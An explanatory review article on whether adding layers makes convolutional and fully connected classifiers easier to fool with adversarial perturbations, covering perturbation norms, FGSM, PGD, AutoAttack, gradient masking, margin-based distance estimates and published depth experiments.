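# How depth affects the adversarial vulnerability of convolutional networks, and which architectural remedies have been proposed

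## Adversarial perturbations, depth and how vulnerability is measured

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry", by passing the pixel values through a sequence of learned filters. CNNs classify ordinary photographs very well but fail on images altered by an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the input, limited in size and often invisible to people, chosen to make the network's prediction wrong. Adding layers has made CNNs more accurate. It has also often made the simplest kind of CNN easier to fool, though some experiments show the reverse. The outcome depends on the network's initial weights, training and architecture, and on the attack used in the experiment.

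### A plain CNN, layer by layer

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across this grid. At each position, a 3×3 filter multiplies the values beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and this number is its width, m. The network then applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. Without it, two convolutions in a row would amount to a single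 linear operation. Pooling layers shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 window. The network ends with fully connected layers, where every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. The last of these layers outputs one score, or logit, per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

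The VGG networks, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), are a well-known example. They use 3×3 filters, five pooling layers and three fully connected layers. Their width starts at 64 and doubles after most pooling layers, up to 512. Depth, written L, is the number of convolutional and fully connected layers, excluding ReLU and pooling, which have no weights. The networks have between eight and sixteen convolutional layers, so L ranges from 11 to 19. Across this range, deeper networks had lower classification error on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

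In all of these networks each layer feeds only the next. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, called such networks "plain" to distinguish them from networks with shortcuts around layers. They also found that adding layers to a plain network can increase its error. On CIFAR-10 a 56-layer plain network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images, and on ImageNet the validation error rose from 27.94% at 18 layers to 28.54% at 34. The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, so the higher error comes from the training and not from a limit on what the network can represent.

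This complicates any comparison of robustness, because a very deep plain network may also be badly trained. Initialisation can also change with depth. Simonyan and Zisserman, for example, initialised several layers of their deeper networks with weights from the trained 11-layer network.

### How large a perturbation is

Researchers mostly use two measures of a perturbation's size. The perturbation δ is a list of d numbers, one for each input value. Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, and its l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with budget epsilon (ε) may use any δ whose norm is at most ε, provided the result is still a valid image.

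The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255: no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the l2 norm of the change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

An epsilon is hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that an l-infinity budget ε∞ corresponds to an lp budget of ε∞ · d^(1/p). On CIFAR-10, every perturbation within 8/255 per value has an l2 norm of at most 1.74, but an l2 budget of 1.74 also permits large changes to a few pixels, which the l-infinity limit forbids. The common l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is only about 2.3/255 per value.

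Both norms only roughly approximate what people can see. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of limit highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They still defend it because it makes robustness well defined, and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

They also describe two ways to score a network. One fixes ε and measures the damage done by the worst perturbation within that limit, usually as robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly. The other finds the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong prediction for each image and averages the sizes. The two scores can rank networks differently. Suppose every image of network A lies 0.4 from a wrong prediction, while half of network B's images lie at 0.1 and half at 1.0. B has the larger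 average distance, 0.55, but at ε = 0.2 its robust accuracy is only 50%, compared with 100% for A.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks rely on the input gradient, the derivative of a loss or a class score with respect to each input value. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that training tries to make small. It is high when a network with weights θ gives image x a low probability for its true class y. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

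x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

A linear score shows why such tiny changes are enough. If the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs and every weight has magnitude 0.01, moving each input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. When the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, contrary to the prevailing guess that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

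A single step is a blunt tool when the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The projection Π returns the image to the permitted set after each step. For an l-infinity budget, it clips every value to within ε of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point in that set, and the experimenter may restart it several times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

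The strength of the attack matters because a weak one makes a network look robust. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. Part of that gap probably arises because FGSM was designed for l-infinity but is measured here in l2, though few would attribute the whole gap to the choice of norm.

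PGD can also give misleading results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute its failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. The gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its predictions, but it can make the computed gradient round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

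Their answer, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from a ratio of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot change. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
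- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of test images correctly under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full set. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

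Even so, an attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, since a better attack may exist. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a given size causes a misclassification, gives a lower bound. For one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proved lower bound of 93.32% and measured 93.96% with AutoAttack, an unusually small gap.

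### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. The rescaled scores above are one example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks that worked around it broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

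"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three causes of obfuscated gradients: operations with missing or wrong gradients, randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. The third is directly relevant to depth. If the gradient vanishes as it passes back through many layers, PGD may miss adversarial examples that exist, and the deeper network will seem more robust than it is.

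Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which can only query the network, beats a white-box attack, which has full access to its weights.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial perturbations where the gradient-based attack finds none.
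- A much larger epsilon does not bring more successes.

Each of these should be impossible for an attack that works properly. With an unlimited budget, for instance, an attacker can replace the whole image. Any of these signs is a reason to suspect gradient masking, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defence is free of it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking in defences that inject noise. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, also cites evidence of masking under some settings of TRADES, a well-established method of robust training.

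### The margin, the gradient and the distance to a wrong answer

Attacks measure a network's vulnerability, but explaining it requires looking at how the network's scores respond to the input. For a network with d inputs and K class scores, the Jacobian J is the K×d matrix of derivatives of each score with respect to each input (10×3,072 for CIFAR-10). A small perturbation δ changes the scores by approximately Jδ. Each layer also has its own Jacobian, which describes how a perturbation grows or shrinks as it passes through that layer.

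The Jacobian describes a function's behaviour near one image, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the function can enlarge the distance between any two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest number K for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never enlarges a distance. For a function with a single output on a convex domain, the constant in the l2 norm equals the largest gradient norm in the domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

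Sensitivity alone does not decide whether a prediction flips. That also depends on the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class c and the highest other score. Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of class c over a rival class j. The prediction is about to change where g reaches zero, a set of points known as the decision boundary. Near x,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

so to reach the boundary the attacker needs ∇g(x) · δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve: |∇g · δ| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. A well-chosen δ attains the limit, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size

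distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

The dual norm is l2 for an l2 attacker. For an l-infinity attacker it is l1, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because such an attacker can change every input value at once. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula and uses it to train networks that keep images far from the boundary. With more than two classes, the distance to the closest boundary is the smallest ratio over all the other classes, and that boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class whose score is 3 below the top score, with a gradient norm of 10, has a boundary at distance 0.3, which is closer than the 0.5 for a class whose score is 2 below with a norm of 4.

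Invented numbers for three networks and one image show how the two quantities interact, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031):

| Network | Margin | l1 norm of the margin's gradient | Estimated distance | Prediction at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 40 | 0.05 (12.8/255) | holds |
| Deep, same margin | 2 | 100 | 0.02 (5.1/255) | flips |
| Deep, larger margin | 8 | 100 | 0.08 (20.4/255) | holds |

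Both deep networks have a gradient 2.5 times as large as the shallow network's, but one is more vulnerable than the shallow network and the other is less vulnerable. Similarly, multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both the gradient and the margin ten times as large, so the distance to the decision boundary doesn't change. A finding that input gradients grow with depth is therefore a reason to suspect that vulnerability grows too, but confirming this requires checking the margins.

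Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, and this estimate predicted the damage well in their experiments. But the loss gradient also depends on the network's confidence, so it needs even more careful interpretation. With two classes and cross-entropy, it equals the margin's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor has magnitude 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so a very confident network can have a tiny loss gradient even when its margin changes steeply with the input.

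The distance formula is exact for linear classifiers and an estimate for all others, since the gradient may change before the perturbation reaches the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned it into a guarantee by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient within a radius R of x. No perturbation smaller than both R and the resulting ratio can change the prediction. They preferred this local bound to one based on the global Lipschitz constant because an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over wide regions, with sharp transitions between them. These transitions make the global constant very large, even though images far from them are safe. In their experiments, the local bounds on the gradient were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

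### Adversarial training

Standard training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E denotes the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns, which the procedure generates afresh as the weights change. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of about 46% against PGD at 8/255, and it is one of the few early defences that later attacks did not overturn: AutoAttack lowered the figure for their released model only to 44.04%. Because this objective acts directly on the ratio of margin to gradient,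 which standard training leaves largely to chance, a relation between depth and vulnerability found under standard training need not hold under adversarial training.

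## What experiments on depth have found

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether extra layers make a network with standard training easier to fool. In some, plain networks became several times more sensitive with depth. In others, depth made little difference or the deeper network was harder to fool. One reason is that researchers seldom changed depth alone. The deeper network often also had more parameters, more pooling, shortcuts around its layers, or a different clean accuracy (the share of unmodified images it classifies correctly).

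### Plain CNNs and the susceptibility ratio

The strongest evidence that vulnerability grows with depth comes from Kent's *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022). Chaos theory studies systems in which nearly identical starting states drift apart over time, often exponentially. Kent treated a network as such a system, with depth in place of time, and tracked images and their perturbed copies from layer to layer. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts, a tiny difference at the input grew by a factor of about 747 by the output, an average of 44% per layer.

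Kent calls this factor the susceptibility ratio. For an image x, a perturbation δ and a network that outputs the scores h(x), it is

ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|,

where |v| is the root mean square of the entries of v, a version of the l2 norm that does not grow with the number of entries. The ratio for a whole network is the geometric mean of ψ over many images and perturbation sizes. To find δ, the attack takes five gradient steps that push the two sets of scores as far apart as possible, and rescales the perturbation to a fixed size after each step.

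For the main test, Kent built plain CNNs with 2 to 64 convolutional layers and a small final stage. All layers in a network have the same width, either 32, 64, 128 or 256 channels. Batch normalisation, which gives each channel a standard mean and spread, follows each convolution. The spatial grid shrinks only in the first layer and at the end, so adding layers adds no pooling. Kent trained the networks on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs in 101 classes, and measured the ratio only on test images that every trained model classified correctly. The ranges below cover the four widths.

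| Convolutional layers | Ratio before training, on random noise | Ratio after training, on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 | 577–610 |
| 4 | 0.61–1.02 | 1,470–1,696 |
| 8 | 1.28–2.79 | 2,144–2,537 |
| 16 | 7.1–15.5 | 2,361–2,846 |
| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 |

The trained networks' ratio rose about fivefold from 2 to 32 layers, but most of the increase came at shallow depths. Going from 2 to 4 layers multiplied the ratio by 2.5 to 2.9, and going from 16 to 32 by only 1.1 to 1.3. Kent describes this growth as closer to logarithmic than exponential. Before training, the growth was roughly exponential up to 32 layers. From 32 to 64 layers, the ratio fell at every width before training and at three of the four widths after training. Kent does not explain this drop. The difficulty of training very deep plain networks can't be the whole reason, because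 the drop also occurs in untrained networks.

Width had no consistent effect on vulnerability, even though going from 32 to 256 channels multiplies the weights in most layers by 64. Parameter count is therefore unlikely to be the reason vulnerability rises with depth.

Like the input gradient, the susceptibility ratio does not account for the margin. Kent estimates the distance to a wrong answer by dividing the distance from the current scores to the nearest tie by the ratio. With scores of 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1, the nearest tie is where the top two classes both score 1.35, a root-mean-square distance of about 0.47. If the ratio is 25, the estimated distance to a wrong answer is 0.019.

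Kent also found that networks with higher susceptibility ratios tended to be less accurate under attack (the correlation was −0.911 for perturbations of size 0.01), so their margins evidently did not grow enough to compensate. But Kent used a five-step attack, which is weak compared with AutoAttack, and a stronger one might rank the networks differently.

### Networks with skip connections

Unlike the plain CNNs, Kent's ResNets had ratios that changed little with depth. The ratios were 781 at 18 layers, 791 at 34, 854 at 50, 893 at 101 and 847 at 152. If ResNet18's growth of 44% per layer had continued, the 152-layer network would have enlarged a perturbation by a factor of about 10²⁴. The largest increase, between 34 and 50 layers, may be partly due to a change of design, since He and colleagues built the ResNets with up to 34 layers from two-layer blocks and the deeper ones from three-layer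 blocks. Under attack, the ResNets' accuracy was similar to that of a plain CNN with two convolutional layers.

ResNets differ from Kent's plain CNNs in width and pooling as well as in their shortcuts. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) is mainly about a method for computing the outputs of all layers jointly, but it includes a closer comparison. They trained residual networks and "chain" networks, which are the same networks without the shortcuts, on CIFAR-10. Both have the same number of parameters and use batch normalisation. Each network has three blocks of n pairs of convolutional layers, where n is the depth setting, so a setting of 4 means 24 convolutions. The attack was FGSM with an l-infinity budget.

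The residual networks became more robust as layers were added, and the sufficiently deep ones withstood the attack better than their chain counterparts. Cazenavette and colleagues report that the deep chain networks struggled to train, as the plain networks of He and colleagues did. This alone could lower their accuracy under attack, and Cazenavette and colleagues do not claim that chain networks grow more vulnerable with depth. Among networks of twice the width, however, the chain versions were more robust than the residual ones at depth settings 3 and 4. These residual networks reached zero training loss very early, and their weights stopped changing before the phase of training that usually brought the largest gains in robustness.

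Other measurements on ResNets alone also suggest that depth matters little. In *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) tested five sizes of ResNet on image datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They concluded that larger models do not significantly improve robustness, although they take far more resources to train. A revised version in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), covers ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and six attacks, including PGD and DeepFool.

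Meyers used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating the time until a patient dies or a part fails, to study how much computing time an attacker needs before the network makes a mistake. Deeper ResNets withstood attack slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to process each image, which slows the attacker. An attacker with a faster computer could cancel that gain. The result fits Kent's nearly flat ratios, though survival time doesn't measure how far each image lies from a decision boundary. The experiments used learning rates from 10 down to 0.000001, a range so wide that some networks probably trained poorly.

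### Fully connected networks and network traffic

Outside image classification, robustness declines steeply with depth in network intrusion detection, which sorts records of computer traffic into benign and malicious. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers on such records, trained the same designs on MNIST digits, and attacked both with FGSM.

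Each traffic record has 78 features, rescaled to unit variance, so an epsilon of 0.1 lets the attacker change each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The middle columns below give the share of malicious records that the network still detects. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer widths.

| Hidden layers | Parameters (traffic) | Malicious records detected, ε = 0.06 | Malicious records detected, ε = 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
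|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,500 | 97.8% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 95.6% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 145,200 | 95.4% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 153,400 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

All five networks were about 99.9% accurate on clean traffic, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of the damage because about four in five records are benign. At ε = 0.1, the five-layer network detected no malicious records but was still 80% accurate overall.

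The networks differ in width as well as depth, and the deepest has thirty times as many parameters as the shallowest. But parameter count alone fits the results poorly. The four-layer network has almost five times as many parameters as the three-layer one and detected slightly more malicious records at ε = 0.1. The five-layer network has only 6% more parameters than the four-layer one but did far worse. Some of this unevenness may be due to chance, since there was only one network per depth.

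On MNIST, by contrast, the deeper networks kept more of their accuracy at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.04 the five-layer network scored slightly lower than the one-layer network (73.4% against 76.4%). A ranking that changes with ε is weak evidence that depth either helps or hurts robustness, particularly when it comes from a one-step attack. The clean accuracies are also low for MNIST, where a network with a single hidden layer can exceed 97%.

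elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the contrast to the number of inputs. An image has so many that even a shallow network is vulnerable, they argue, which leaves little for depth to add. Kent's results are hard to square with this, since the ratio rose fivefold on photographs, which have many more inputs than MNIST digits.

A larger follow-up removes one of the doubts about the traffic result. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of the same kind of network. They varied the number of input features from 12 to 123, the activation function (ReLU, tanh or ELU), and whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off units. They also added two attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. The average attack success rate rose with depth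 under all three attacks, at every epsilon and with every activation function. The rise was much gentler with ReLU than with tanh or ELU, and dropout made little difference.

So the decline on traffic data is not specific to FGSM. It is unclear how far this result applies to CNNs, because these networks have no convolutions or pooling, their widths still vary with depth, and the attacker may independently change features that depend on one another in real traffic.

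### Where extra layers helped

One of the earliest depth experiments, reported in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), found the opposite pattern. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had a theoretical reason to expect depth to help. They proved upper limits on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers, and the limit is usually higher for quadratic ones. They argue that a more flexible classifier can use the shape of the object, while an inflexible one must rely on weak cues, such as a slight difference in average brightness, which a small perturbation can erase.

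Their experiments support this only in part. They scaled all images to an l2 norm of 1 and measured the average size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction. On the task of telling handwritten fours from fives, the average rose from 0.08 for a linear classifier to 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one. On the harder task of telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04, so the more flexible classifiers were no more robust.

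Fawzi and colleagues then compared CNNs with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each layer had 50 channels and 5×5 filters and ended in pooling. They used DeepFool to measure robustness as the l2 norm of the perturbation relative to that of the image, and stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had a classification error of about 35%. Robustness rose clearly from one layer to two and only marginally from two to three. Changing the number of channels in a one-layer network barely affected robustness. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were equally fragile, and a perturbation of about 0.3% of the image's norm was enough to change either network's prediction.

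This conflicts with Kent's results, in which sensitivity rose fastest between two and four layers. Pooling is one possible explanation. In the experiment by Fawzi and colleagues, each added layer also roughly halves the grid's width and height. The final layer therefore receives roughly 50 × 16 × 16 = 12,800 values in the one-layer network and about 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 in the three-layer one. The one-layer network may be fragile because its final layer adds up so many small changes, not because it lacks depth.

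Early stopping may also have affected the comparison, because it equalised the networks' accuracy but not the length of their training. Cazenavette and colleagues saw robustness decline during training in one test of an ordinary feed-forward network, so a network that stops earlier may be more robust for that reason alone. Matching clean accuracy is still better than ignoring it, but the method of matching can introduce another difference between the networks.

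*ROBY* (2020), which proposes a robustness measure based on decision boundaries, also reports that attacks succeed less often against fully connected networks with more layers. Together with the traffic results, this means that attack success has no single trend with depth, even in the simplest kind of layered network.

Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, found that depth helped ResNets withstand random pixel changes, though this isn't adversarial vulnerability in the usual sense. They inverted up to 200 randomly chosen pixels in each MNIST image, without using the network's gradient. In some tests they changed only pixels in the digit, the background or the edges. They trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers to about 99% accuracy. With three of the four kinds of noise, the 50-layer network withstood the first 50 or so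 changes well and the 34-layer network did not. With edge noise, the deeper the network, the better it did.

Resistance to random noise does not reliably indicate resistance to an attacker. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers the two differ by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their linear digit classifier tolerated random perturbations about twelve times as large as adversarial ones (0.97 against 0.08). Depth also did not explain the differences between architectures in Cheng and Hu's noise experiment. With 200 edge pixels changed, accuracy was 39.7% for ResNet-50, 73.2% for VGG-19 and 60.9% for a network with a single hidden layer.

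### Clean accuracy and attack strength

When deeper models look more vulnerable in comparisons of published ImageNet models, accuracy may explain the difference better than depth. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 published ImageNet models from seven families. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the model, using an iterative version of FGSM for the l-infinity norm and the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method, for l2. These attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so perturbation size was a better measure of robustness than success rate.

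AlexNet, the shallowest of the 18 with eight layers, was the most robust. Much deeper and more accurate models needed smaller perturbations. For the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, Su and colleagues fitted the relation

distortion = a + b · log(classification error).

According to this fit, halving the error lowers the l-infinity perturbation needed to fool a model by about 0.02, or roughly 60% of AlexNet's value. The deeper models also had different filters, connections and training, so plotting robustness against depth across all 18 models would not isolate the effect of depth.

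Within families, the deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were slightly more robust than their shallower relatives, in that fooling them took slightly larger l-infinity perturbations. They were generally also more accurate, whereas in the overall comparison higher accuracy went with lower robustness. Versions within a family can differ in more than depth, however, and two of these families are not plain CNNs. Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side, and DenseNets connect each layer to all later layers in the same block. Su and colleagues found that architecture mattered more than size.

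The results also depended heavily on the attack. Ordinary FGSM made a model predict a chosen wrong class less than 3% of the time at every setting, but ten steps of the iterative version achieved a very good success rate on all the models. With targeted FGSM alone, all 18 models would have looked robust, and any trend with depth would have been meaningless.

### A comparison that would isolate depth

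A clean test of depth would change only the number of layers in one plain design. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network could have 3×3 filters, ReLU, 64 channels throughout, one fully connected layer at the end, and two pooling steps that divide the convolutions into three stages. Versions with 3, 6, 12 and 24 convolutional layers would divide them equally among the stages, and the feature maps would shrink by the same amount in every version.

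This design cannot keep the parameter count fixed. A 3×3 layer with m input and m output channels has 9m² weights, or 36,864 at a width of 64, so going from 6 to 24 layers roughly quadruples the total. Halving the width to 32 would restore the total but change a second variable. The practical solution is to test depth both at constant width and at constant parameter count. If vulnerability rises with depth in both cases, neither width nor parameter count alone explains it. Matching parameter count is not enough without also controlling where the layers go. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that robustness differed by about 6% between adversarially trained networks with different distributions of depth, even though each had about 20 million parameters.

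Extra 3×3 layers also let each unit respond to a larger area of the image. Another set of networks could add layers with 1×1 filters, which increase depth without enlarging that area.

Normalisation and skip connections need their own comparisons. Batch normalisation repeatedly resets the scale of the signal, which Kent argues limits how far a perturbation can grow. The experiment should therefore train four versions of the network at each depth: one with neither feature, one with only normalisation, one with only skip connections, and one with both. All four should use the same rule to set their initial weights, and each needs several training runs from different random starts, because a difference between two single networks may be due to chance.

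To account for differences in clean accuracy, experiments should compare networks both at the end of the same training schedule and at checkpoints with equal accuracy. They should separately report any networks that do not reach the training loss of the shallow ones, because their results reflect the difficulty of training more than robustness. The attacks should use only images that all the networks classify correctly.

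The experiment should use AutoAttack with several budgets in both l-infinity and l2. Networks given standard training usually lose almost all their accuracy at 8/255, so networks of every depth would score near zero there, and the l-infinity budgets should start well below 1/255. Searching for the smallest successful perturbation would avoid dependence on any single budget. The experimenter should also check for gradient masking and record the margin and the dual norm of its gradient for every image. If the distance to a wrong answer shrinks with depth, the experimenter could use these measurements to tell whether the gradient grew, the margin fell, or both.

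Kent's study is the closest of the existing studies to this design. It keeps width and pooling constant and uses a shared set of correctly classified images, but it does not use a strong attack or include a version without normalisation.

### When the evidence supports the pattern

The evidence that vulnerability grows with depth is strongest for plain CNNs with standard training, constant width, batch normalisation and 2 to 32 convolutional layers. Even in these networks, the increase slows well before 32 layers and usually reverses at 64. Fully connected networks on traffic data show a steeper decline in robustness, including under iterative attacks, but their widths change along with their depth.

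The pattern does not hold in networks with skip connections, where the measured effect of depth ranges from a slight increase in sensitivity to a modest gain in robustness. It also does not hold in very shallow CNNs where each added layer has its own pooling. Layers are most free to enlarge a perturbation in plain CNNs without normalisation, but these experiments include only two sets of results for such networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are about equally vulnerable, and the small networks tested by Fawzi and colleagues do not become more vulnerable with depth.

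## How stacked layers can multiply a perturbation

Each layer of a plain network receives the previous layer's output, including any change a perturbation has caused there. If every layer enlarges that change a little, the enlargements compound with depth. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, one of the earliest papers on adversarial perturbations, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first applied this argument to a trained network. The argument gives a valid upper limit on how much a network can amplify a perturbation, but the measured amplification in deep networks is usually far below it.

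### The product bound

A layer's gain is the factor by which it enlarges or shrinks a perturbation passing through it. The gain depends on the perturbation's direction, and its largest possible value is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer has constant K₁ and the second K₂. Two inputs u and v leave the first layer at most K₁‖u − v‖ apart, and the second layer can enlarge this distance by at most K₂:

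‖f₂(f₁(u)) − f₂(f₁(v))‖ ≤ K₂ ‖f₁(u) − f₁(v)‖ ≤ K₂K₁ ‖u − v‖.

Repeating the step for L layers gives the product bound:

Lip(f) ≤ K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L.

If every layer has a constant of 1.5, four layers can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of about 5 (1.5⁴) and ten layers by about 58 (1.5¹⁰). With a constant of 0.9, ten layers would shrink every perturbation to at most 35% of its size. The bound therefore grows with depth only if the layers' constants are above 1.

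A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. It equals the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm, which is the most that W can stretch any input. Luo and colleagues still give the product of the layers' spectral norms as the basic bound for networks of linear or convolutional layers.

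### The gain of convolutions, ReLU and pooling

A convolution is also a linear operation, but its matrix is very large. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 grid turns 65,536 numbers into 65,536 others, so the matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. With 3×3 filters, nearly all of these entries are zero, and the rest are copies of the layer's 36,864 weights.

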